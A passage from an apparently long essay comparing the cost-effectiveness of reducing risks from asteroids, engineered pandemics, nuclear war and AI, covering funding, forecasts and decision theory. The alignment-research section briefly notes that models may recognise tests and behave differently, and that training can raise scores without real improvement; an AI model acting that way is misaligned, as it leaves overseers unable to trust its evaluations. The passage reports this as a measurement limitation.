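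Skilled people may now be scarcer than money. The 13 funders have about 140 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Without that person, it says, the money would usually sit unused for longer. A recruitment post may overstate the job's importance, but Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

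Some small projects still go unfunded even when reviewers endorse them. Manifund describes a $1 million round in 2026 that received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, at about $30,000 each. A donor who can find good small projects may do more with $30,000 than one who adds it to a large foundation's budget.

A commenter on the forum post *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* asks whether neglectedness should depend on expected future spending instead of past spending. The difference could be very large for AI. Smith cites an estimate that philanthropists could gain $370 billion in assets if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to nearly $40 billion. If 5 per cent of those donations went to AI safety, they would roughly double the 2026 total. But the share sales may not happen, and nobody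 knows what the new donors would fund.

Money given later is also a poor substitute for money given now if dangerous AI arrives soon. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. If the danger is decades away, the new donors will have plenty of time to help, and a donor today has a stronger reason to consider pandemics or nuclear war.

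## What interventions achieve for their cost

To work out how much a programme reduces a risk for its cost, an analyst has to estimate the reduction and divide it by what the programme costs. Spending figures alone don't show this. Analysts can make the estimate with some confidence only for asteroids. For engineered pandemics, it depends on several guesses multiplied together, and for nuclear war and AI there is even less evidence to use.

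### The search for large asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It made sense to start with the largest because, as Newberry explains in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, an asteroid's mass is the best guide to how destructive it would be, and astronomers can estimate mass from diameter.

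The search for these asteroids was cheap. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on detection in the mid-2000s, or $40 million over ten years at that rate. Astronomers have now found about 95 per cent of these asteroids. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that one hits the Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century. Ord's estimate for the coming century, which takes the search into account, is 1 in 120,000, a 24-fold fall.

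No asteroid changed course because of this. The search only changed what people know, and if astronomers had found one heading for the Earth, somebody would still have had to deflect it. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* notes that Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, assumed that asteroid defences would work half the time. Before the search began, its chance of preventing an impact was therefore roughly:

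Chance of an impact in a century: 1 in 5,000  
Share of the asteroids found: 0.95  
Chance of deflecting one: 0.5  
Product: about 1 in 10,500

If such an impact killed everybody, the search saved about 760,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $50 each. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the cost was about $500 a life. Neither figure includes the cost of a deflection mission, which would be needed only if an asteroid were on course to hit Earth.

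A small risk can be worth reducing if it is easy to reduce. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 500 times a 1-in-5,000 chance of an asteroid impact. But if every such impact would end humanity, $40 million spent on AI risk would have to remove about a thousandth of that risk to do as much good as the asteroid search did.

Most of the cheap protection against extinction by asteroids has already been bought, and the next stage would cost much more per life saved. AI Impacts cites a 2010 report on a programme to track 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across and to test a way of deflecting one. The estimated cost was $250 million a year for a little under a decade. (NASA ran such a test in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.) If $2.5 billion halved the remaining 1-in-120,000 risk, it would save about 33,000 lives in expectation,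 at $75,000 each. The programme would also protect cities from smaller impacts, which might justify it.

Matheny's own estimate counted future people. If humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, extinction would destroy 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he found that a deflection system would save a year of life for about $2.50. They put the system's cost at $1 billion. If it worked half the time, these figures would imply an extinction risk of only 1 in 20 million. With Ord's 1-in-a-million risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets, a system that worked equally often could cost $20 billion and still save a year of life for $2.50.

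He also concluded that the usual values placed on a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, as quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). The article contrasts this with a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh, who valued each present and future life at $50,000 and arrived at $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world economy. Both figures are upper limits on what protection would be worth. They don't show how much useful protection there is to buy, and finding most of the large asteroids cost a tiny fraction of either figure.

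### Better health systems

Future pathogens cannot be observed directly, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk, which Thorstad recalculated, rest on indirect evidence. The simplest comes from a 2008 survey at a conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would.

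They also started from a detailed assessment of laboratory accidents:

American research accidentally causes a global pandemic: 0.002% to 0.1% a year  
Doubled to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four to include other countries: 0.016% to 0.8%  
Multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic is an existential catastrophe: 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷

They admit that the 1 in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary.

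Their last method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, which means that each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an attack less common by the same factor, about three for chemical and biological attacks. If this pattern holds for even the largest death tolls, an attack has a 0.0014 per cent chance of killing more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of the attacks that deadly end in extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A similar calculation for wars gives 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is a very long extrapolation, because most recorded attacks killed few people or none.

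For the cost, they used a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards would take $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. They rounded this to $250 billion for a century. The World Bank expected the improvements to prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed they would cut existential risk by only 1 per cent, since an attacker who wanted to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. The cost of saving a year of life is then:

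Cost ÷ (expected catastrophes per century × years of life lost in each × share of risk removed)

Survey: $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125  
Lowest accident estimate: $250 billion ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = about $1,600

The two results use the same cost and the same 1 per cent figure, so the 12,500-fold difference between them comes entirely from their estimates of the risk.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare these results with the cost of preventing ordinary biological attacks. Even for attacks that kill up to 100,000 people, the same $250 billion programme would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved, so they conclude that preventing extinction is at least 100 times more cost-effective. But they count the whole cost against one kind of attack at a time, and they leave out natural pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If the World Bank is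 right, and a pandemic that bad comes once a century, preventing a fifth of them would save the United States an expected $3.2 trillion. That is 13 times the cost of the whole programme, which would therefore pay for itself even without counting any reduction in extinction risk.

The existential benefit alone is less persuasive to a government that cares mainly about people alive now. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, the cost per year of life was $1,300 to $52,000 using the survey's estimates and $190,000 to $16 million using the other two methods. Rich countries commonly accept costs below $100,000. On these figures, the spending costs less than that if the risk is above about 0.026 per cent a century. Ord's estimate of 3.3 per cent for engineered pandemics is far above that level, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 per cent is below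 it.

Some measures might work against any pathogen, including engineered ones. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes reusable respirators that filter out about 99 per cent of particles, cost less than $50 and can last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity have estimated that supplying the world's essential workers with them would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. Counting only people alive today, if the stockpile cut the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics by a tenth, each life saved would cost about $9,400 on Ord's figures and millions of dollars on the superforecasters' figures. The one-tenth reduction is an assumption, but respirators might reduce the risk because a shortage of masks in a severe pandemic could keep essential workers at home, interrupting food supplies and hospital care.

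Estimates for existential risk as a whole vary just as widely. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also counts only people alive today. It assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century and an average loss of 32.5 years of life per person. 80,000 Hours reports the result as about $9,200 per year of life, or $300,000 per life, and thinks Lewis was too cautious. It guesses that spending $100 billion could save lives for $1,000 each.

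That guess depends on whether "1 per cent" means one percentage point or 1 per cent of the existing risk. 80,000 Hours suggests that $100 billion could reduce existential threats "by over 1%", and then calculates the benefit of a whole percentage point, which is 100 million lives in a population of 10 billion. If the money instead removed 1 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, it would save 3 million lives, at about $33,000 each.

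### Safeguards against AI-assisted attacks

Forecasters have also estimated how safeguards on AI would affect biological risk. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI acquired particular abilities.

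| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and make it harder for users to get around a model's restrictions, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

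Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent. However, the randomised trial of novices found no sign that AI helped them complete the core laboratory tasks.

Such forecasts are also hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that computer security experts can compare their judgements with decades of recorded break-ins, while biology experts have effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks to compare theirs with.

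In a separate model, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps another 10 per cent of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion. If the safeguards prevented nine-tenths of that loss, they would be worth up to about $90 billion a year.

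Those are deaths in epidemics that humanity survives. To calculate extinction risk, we need the share of epidemics that would kill everyone. Using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 1 in 10,000 for that share, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points would lower extinction risk by about 0.0085 percentage points over a century. That is most of the superforecasters' estimate of the total risk from engineered pathogens, but about 1/400 of Ord's.

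### Fewer warheads

Arms reduction has clearly cut the number of nuclear warheads in the world, from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, a fall of 83 per cent. It is much harder to say how far it has reduced the danger.

Even when the world's nuclear arsenals were at their largest, the explosions alone could not have killed everyone. 80,000 Hours calculates that destroying every urban area would take about 175,000 warheads of 800 kilotons each, or 140,000 megatons in total. The world's arsenals peaked at about 15,800 megatons. The cuts since then matter more for nuclear winter, because fewer warheads can start fewer fires. But the worst case modelled by Xia and colleagues involves about 4,400 explosions, which would take little more than a third of today's warheads.

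The cost of the reduction is also hard to estimate. The Cold War ended during the same period, so treaties were not the only cause. Governments saved money on weapons they no longer had to maintain, so some of the cuts may have saved more than they cost.

The gains from arms control may not last, either, because a treaty protects people only as long as governments keep renewing it, whereas a catalogue of asteroid orbits stays useful for decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no provision for a further extension, and a replacement would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists that the two countries could roughly double their deployed warheads within months by loading stored ones onto existing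 missiles. The treaty's combined limit of 3,100 warheads was below the number of explosions in Xia's worst case, but twice that limit would exceed it. China had about 500 warheads in 2024, more than double its arsenal in 2020, and American defence analysts think it may have over 1,000 by 2030.

Reducing the chance of nuclear war could still be a good investment for people alive today. 80,000 Hours guesses that nuclear war has a 1 in 10 chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose $1 billion spent on better early-warning systems and hotlines reduced both chances by a thousandth.

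Deaths prevented in very large wars: 0.1 × 0.1 × 8 billion ÷ 1,000 = 80,000, at $12,500 each  
Deaths prevented in existential catastrophes: 0.0001 × 8 billion ÷ 1,000 = 800, at $1.25 million each

A donor who counts every death today would therefore value the programme 100 times more than one who counts only existential catastrophes. Such programmes can also backfire. For example, persuading a country to stop threatening nuclear retaliation might encourage its rivals to start a conventional war.

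### What alignment research measures

Researchers can measure AI safety work and its immediate results, but not how much it reduces existential risk. A typical alignment experiment compares how often a model misbehaves before and after researchers change its training or add a safeguard. Dividing the difference by the hours or dollars spent gives the progress on that test per unit of effort.

Progress on a test may not carry over to ordinary use, because models may recognise the test and behave differently, and training can improve a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Even a lasting improvement in today's models might not apply to more capable models built differently. None of these experiments can show how much a 10 per cent fall in misbehaviour would reduce the chance of losing control of AI.

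*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, from 2021, tried to compare AI safety work with preparing for a disaster that shuts down electricity and industry. It used two models, whose average estimates of what the preparations achieve per dollar differ about 300-fold. Even so, both gave similar confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on the preparations. Spending on AI safety has grown a lot since, which would strengthen that conclusion if returns diminish, but a higher estimate of the risk from AI would weaken it. Nobody has measured how much either kind of work improves humanity's chance of survival.

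Without such measurements, we can still ask how much AI safety work would have to achieve to match another charity. 80,000 Hours quotes a 2017 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, saves a life for about $7,500. To match that, counting only people alive today, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to save about 133,000 lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0017 percentage points. That is one part in 6,000 of the AI risk on Ord's estimate, and one part in 230 on the superforecasters' estimate.

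Both targets look modest, especially the first. A funder who thinks that doubling a $1.85 billion budget would remove even 1 per cent of the risk should expect to meet both, but nobody has measured how much risk the extra money would remove.

### A worked ranking of three hazards

80,000 Hours ranks nuclear war below pandemics. It reports estimates of extinction risk from biological catastrophe over the next century that range from just over 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which puts its own estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 10,000, at the bottom of that range. It calls progress on nuclear security "somewhat tractable" but knows of several concrete biosecurity measures that are very likely to reduce catastrophic risk. It guesses that well-aimed spending on the two problems is about equal. If they were also equally tractable, pandemics would deserve between 1 and 100 times the priority of nuclear war.

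It considers AI somewhat more pressing than pandemics, though "probably not massively" so. It thinks the risk from AI is larger and the field more neglected, but that progress is easier in biosecurity because the science is well established and experts agree more about what to do.

To rank all three hazards, we can again divide each risk by current spending, assuming at first that the hazards are equally tractable. The table uses $1.85 billion for AI safety, which is what donors expect to give in 2026. It uses $1.15 billion for pandemics and $1.035 billion for nuclear war, both of which include philanthropy plus $1 billion of well-targeted government spending. The results are in percentage points of risk per billion dollars of yearly spending.

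| Hazard | Ord's probabilities | Superforecasters' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.4 | 0.21 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2.9 | 0.009 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.07 |

AI comes first on both sets of probabilities. Pandemics come second on Ord's and last on the superforecasters'.

Suppose one hazard is ten times as tractable as the other two, or a tenth as tractable. This is a demanding test, because Cotton-Barratt's formula gave only a sixfold difference between a fairly easy problem and an extremely hard one.

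| Change in tractability | Order on Ord's probabilities | Order on the superforecasters' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI, pandemics, nuclear | AI, nuclear, pandemics |
| AI ten times higher | AI, pandemics, nuclear | AI, nuclear, pandemics |
| AI ten times lower | Pandemics, AI, nuclear | Nuclear, AI, pandemics |
| Pandemics ten times higher | Pandemics, AI, nuclear | AI, pandemics, nuclear |
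| Pandemics ten times lower | AI, pandemics, nuclear | AI, nuclear, pandemics |
| Nuclear ten times higher | AI, pandemics, nuclear | Nuclear, AI, pandemics |
| Nuclear ten times lower | AI, pandemics, nuclear | AI, pandemics, nuclear |

With Ord's probabilities, pandemics overtake AI for first place if they are just 1.9 times as tractable as AI, while nuclear war stays last throughout. Anyone who agrees with 80,000 Hours that biosecurity is the easier field could reasonably put pandemics first. With the superforecasters' probabilities, nuclear war overtakes AI for first place if it is 2.9 times as tractable as AI. Pandemics can overtake nuclear war but never come first.

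AI's lead also depends on how much governments and companies spend on reducing AI risk, which the AI figure leaves out. AI would fall behind pandemics on Ord's probabilities if that spending were $1.6 billion a year, and behind nuclear war on the superforecasters' probabilities if it were $3.5 billion.

Better evidence about what programmes achieve could change whether AI ranks first, because a two- or threefold difference in tractability is enough to displace it. Such evidence would help less in ranking pandemics against nuclear war, because Ord's ratio between those two risks differs from the superforecasters' by a factor of about 250, far more than any plausible difference in how easy the two are to reduce.

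## Choosing under deep uncertainty

Analysts can rank AI, pandemics and nuclear war by multiplying estimates and picking the largest result, but most of these estimates are guesses that nobody can check. Critics say this method lets tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else, rewards exaggerated estimates, ignores effects nobody can foresee and makes no allowance for caution.

### A tiny chance of a vast gain

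Someone who maximises expected value will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In an example from Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to a charity that studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The second gift has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy people to exist. It has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people. Bostrom's calculations are similar, but with 10⁵² lives instead of infinitely many.

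Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson answers that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

It is also surprisingly hard to avoid fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 swaps:

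Prize: 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years  
Chance of getting it: 0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10²¹

A person who takes every swap almost certainly dies that night. Anyone who thinks taking them all was a mistake must either refuse one of the swaps, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a swap in this way timid and taking every swap reckless.

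Timidity has strange results too. A raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives would clearly be better if 99 wins in a hundred saved 10,000 people and the other saved 999. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by at most one, 99 wins in a hundred would save 10¹⁰⁰³ people and the other would save nobody. Someone who still prefers the original raffle has to reject at least one of these improvements.

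Wilkinson also argues from our uncertainty about ancient history. He assumes that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Total value includes everything that has ever happened, including whatever people enjoyed or suffered in ancient Egypt. If we are uncertain enough about that, a long shot can be better by this standard than a guaranteed good we would otherwise prefer, even though neither choice affects Egypt. We might even know that we would go back to preferring the guaranteed good whatever archaeologists found.

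The uncertainty has to be very wide. In Wilkinson's example, its spread must be at least the certain good divided by the chance of winning. If the certain good is one life and the chance of winning is one in a billion, the spread must be at least a billion lives, which is small compared with our uncertainty about the rest of the universe.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses the same test to defend a middle position. People who are uncertain enough about the rest of the world must take most ordinary gambles with a higher expected value, but they may decline one whose advantage depends on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also rejects the view that people must always refuse such gambles, because that view conflicts with very plausible principles of rational choice. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should allow either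 choice.

He also points out that work on existential risk doesn't usually involve a tiny chance of survival. Humanity may well survive without the work, and a programme might raise the chance of survival from 90 to 90.0001 per cent, much as a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. The chance of survival is high either way, so a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities may not count against the programme. According to a forum summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism.

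The size of the shift depends on who is paying. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is meant to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would give it at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one. If smaller sums work in proportion, $1 million has a 1 in 400 million chance and $10,000 a 1 in 40 billion chance. A government that buys the package isn't fanatical in any ordinary sense. A donor who gives $10,000 is acting on a tiny chance of making the difference, though as part of a joint effort with much better odds.

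Fanaticism is a bigger problem if the analyst allows infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain. The ranking of hazards would then depend on which programme is most likely to lead to infinite value, and nobody has any evidence about that. A ranking that includes such payoffs is useless, although there is no full theoretical justification for leaving them out.

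### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the programme with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three programmes are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With ten programmes it will average about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. The shortfall is smaller when the programmes' true values are far apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007.

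In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal applies this to choosing a cause. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing it, moving the least reliable estimates furthest.

To see how this works, measure each programme's advantage over a benchmark charity in powers of ten, so that 0 means equally good and 1 means ten times as good. Before seeing any estimates, we expect an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative programme claims to be 10,000 times as good as the benchmark, which is a score of 4, with an error of 3. A well-tested programme claims to be 10 times as good, a score of 1, with an error of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution:

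Corrected score = claimed score ÷ (1 + error²)

Speculative: 4 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.4, and 10⁰·⁴ = 2.5 times as good  
Well-tested: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and 10⁰·⁸ = 6.3 times as good

The well-tested programme is now ahead. But these figures are medians, and the expected values put the programmes in the opposite order. The remaining uncertainty in each score has a variance of error² ÷ (1 + error²), which is 0.9 for the speculative programme and 0.2 for the other. To get the expected advantage, we add 1.15 times the variance to the corrected score before converting it back:

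Speculative: 10^(0.4 + 1.15 × 0.9) = about 27 times as good  
Well-tested: 10^(0.8 + 1.15 × 0.2) = about 11 times as good

Half of the speculative programme's expected advantage comes from a 1.4 per cent chance that it is more than about 300 times as good as the benchmark. The speculative programme also has a 34 per cent chance of being worse than the benchmark, compared with 4 per cent for the well-tested programme. The correction therefore doesn't settle which to fund, because someone neutral about risk should choose the speculative programme, but a cautious person could reasonably choose the well-tested one.

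The result also depends on what we expected at the start. If we had expected programmes to differ less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the well-tested programme would have a higher median than the speculative one (3.2 against 1.3) and a higher expected value (4.4 against 2.4).

Analysts can estimate that spread from the data when there are many similar programmes. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. The method might work for hundreds of health charities, but three existential hazards are too few to estimate a spread from. An analyst who starts by assuming that very dangerous hazards are very rare will get a low estimate for AI mostly because of that assumption.

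*The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at GiveWell, argues that effective altruists underrate the problems with estimates like these. A comment on the post cites Denrell and Liu's finding that if some estimates are much less reliable than others, picking the highest can lead to predictably bad choices. The commenter worries that this problem affects comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people. The problem is less worrying for comparisons between AI and engineered pandemics, because both estimates are unreliable.

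### Ranking hazards by the strength of the evidence

One proposal is to rank hazards by the strength of the evidence that they could cause extinction, much as doctors grade medical studies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes rank highest because geological disasters have wiped out many species at once. Infectious disease comes next because it has been linked to the loss of single species, such as the golden toad. Causes of past social collapse rank third, followed by wars and famines that killed huge numbers of people quickly. Nuclear war falls in the next group, hazards with a clear mechanism but no precedent. AI is in the lowest group, hazards whose mechanism is unclear. Adopting this ranking would move money towards work on asteroids and volcanoes and away from work on nuclear war and AI.

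But strong evidence can show that a risk is small. Astronomers know that a large asteroid could cause a mass extinction, but also that one is very unlikely to hit the Earth this century. The chance of an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre across is 1 in 120,000. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 12,000 times that, and the superforecasters' is about 460 times, so either could be far too high and AI would still be the greater risk. Even someone who gave Ord's figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise thought AI posed no risk, should put the risk at 1 in 1,000, which is 120 times the asteroid figure.

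Poor evidence is a reason to move an estimate towards what we would expect without that evidence, which may not be zero. If the analyst has already done this, marking the hazard down again for poor evidence counts the same weakness twice. The precedents also vary in relevance. A disease that wiped out a toad with a tiny range is weak evidence about whether a disease could wipe out eight billion people spread across the world.

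Grading is still useful for deciding how far to correct each estimate. It is even more useful for comparing programmes, because a funder can choose a well-tested programme even when the hazard it addresses is poorly understood. For example, respirators filter particles whether or not anyone knows how likely an engineered pandemic is.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Saving a child from malaria changes whom she meets, what work she does and who is born in later centuries. These effects could easily outweigh the life saved, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

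Hilary Greaves thinks uncertainty about an action's effects is harmless in some cases. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so the possibilities cancel out. The difficult cases have reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, as with AI safety research that might also speed up the release of more powerful models. Tarsney mentions the extreme possibility that history is so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

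In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen considers representing this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. He discusses a rule on which a donor should reject an option only if another is better under every probability in the range. He finds that this rule may not require a donor to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children.

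The rule can still exclude some choices. In this invented example, the figures are percentage points of extinction risk:

| Choice | Direct fall in risk | Rise in risk from side effects | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 0.010 | 0.002 to 0.030 | −0.020 to 0.008 |
| Pandemic measures | 0.004 | 0 to 0.001 | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A donor may choose either AI research or pandemic measures, since neither is better than the other on every estimate. But the rule excludes doing nothing, because pandemic measures are better on every estimate.

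This assumes that human survival is good, because the value of the future cancels out of a comparison between hazards only if it is positive. If the future might contain more suffering than happiness, and the range of probabilities is wide enough to include both cases, the rule permits all three choices.

Unawareness raises a further difficulty, because a range of probabilities covers only the possibilities somebody has thought of. The most important effects of a grant may involve technologies or institutions nobody has imagined. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that people who want to do the most good for everyone may therefore have no grounds for judging one action better than another. Lists of existential risks have already changed a lot. Bostrom put nanotechnology first in 2002, but it now gets little attention.

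One reply is that people should use their best guess, even if it is only slightly better than a coin toss. This gives an answer, but a 51 per cent guess about the next thousand years could easily become 49 per cent after another hour's thought, and it would be strange to move a billion dollars each time the guess flipped. Another reply is to ignore the effects we can't judge and compare the rest. That could favour distributing malaria nets over working on existential risk, because it may leave out the long future that makes survival seem so valuable.

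The best reply is that we are more clueless about some things than others. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has at least one lasting effect. Some ways of preventing it also have fewer obvious side effects than others. Stockpiling masks, for example, is unlikely to start an arms race, while AI research and nuclear policy are more likely to backfire. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to give those two somewhat less priority, and to prefer programmes that people can stop or reverse if they go wrong.

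### Risk and ambiguity

Someone who maximises expected value considers a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives as good as saving 100 for certain. Many people would prefer to save the 100 for certain, and some theories of rational choice allow this. Beckstead and Thomas describe a theory by Lara Buchak in which a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. One way is to start with the value of the worst outcome, then add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability.

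Richard Pettigrew has used this kind of theory to argue that risk-averse longtermists might have reason to hasten extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90 per cent chance of a good future worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −50, and that extinction is worth 0.

Neutral about risk: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4  
Averse to risk: −50 + 0.9² × 60 = −1.4

The risk-averse person would judge extinction better than survival. That judgment depends heavily on how likely and how bad the terrible future is. If it were worth −20, survival would be worth 4.3 even to the risk-averse person. Most people would also reject a theory that implied they should hasten extinction. A more sensible response to the same fear is to make a terrible future less likely, for example by preventing a permanent tyranny.

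Risk aversion can also support work to prevent extinction, depending on what people are averse to. Some want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, and others want to avoid the chance that their own money achieves nothing. The table compares a programme that certainly saves 1,000 lives with one that cuts a 10 per cent extinction risk by 0.0001 percentage points. It counts only people alive today and uses the squared probabilities for both kinds of risk aversion.

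| Attitude to risk | Saving 1,000 lives | Cutting extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Averse to bad outcomes for the world | 1,000 | 14,400 |
| Averse to making no difference | 1,000 | 0.008 |

Rethink Priorities, a research group that has built models for comparing causes, found a similar split. Existential risk work tends to do better if people want to avoid the worst outcomes, and worse if they want to be confident of making a difference. Tarsney thinks people should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference they personally make.

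In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao argues that people should consider their decisions together. Over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value, because good and bad luck tend to even out. If a donor funds 1,000 independent projects that each have a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 23,000. But existential risk projects are often not independent. A thousand AI safety projects might all be useless if advanced AI turns out to be harmless, or if developers build it in a way nobody expected.

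Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second urn. Existential risks are like the second urn because their probabilities are uncertain. The next table shows how many people alive today a programme would save in expectation if it removed a thousandth of the risk from one hazard. It treats Ord's existential catastrophes as extinctions.

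| Hazard | Lives saved on Ord's estimate | Lives saved on the superforecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 800,000 | 30,400 |
| Engineered pandemics | 267,000 | 800 |
| Nuclear war | 8,000 | 5,900 |

A donor who wants to be sure of achieving something might judge each programme by its lower figure. Nuclear war would then rank above pandemics, because its two estimates are close. A donor who fears the worst might use the higher figures, which put pandemics far above nuclear war. AI ranks first on both sets of figures if the programmes cost the same.

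### Four ways to spend the money

A risk-neutral donor with $10,000 is usually right to give it all to work on the hazard that looks best to fund, because such a small sum won't use up the good opportunities. A foundation with $1 billion would be wrong to do the same, since returns would probably fall before the money ran out. Thousands of small donors can also make this mistake if they all follow the same ranking without checking what the others have given.

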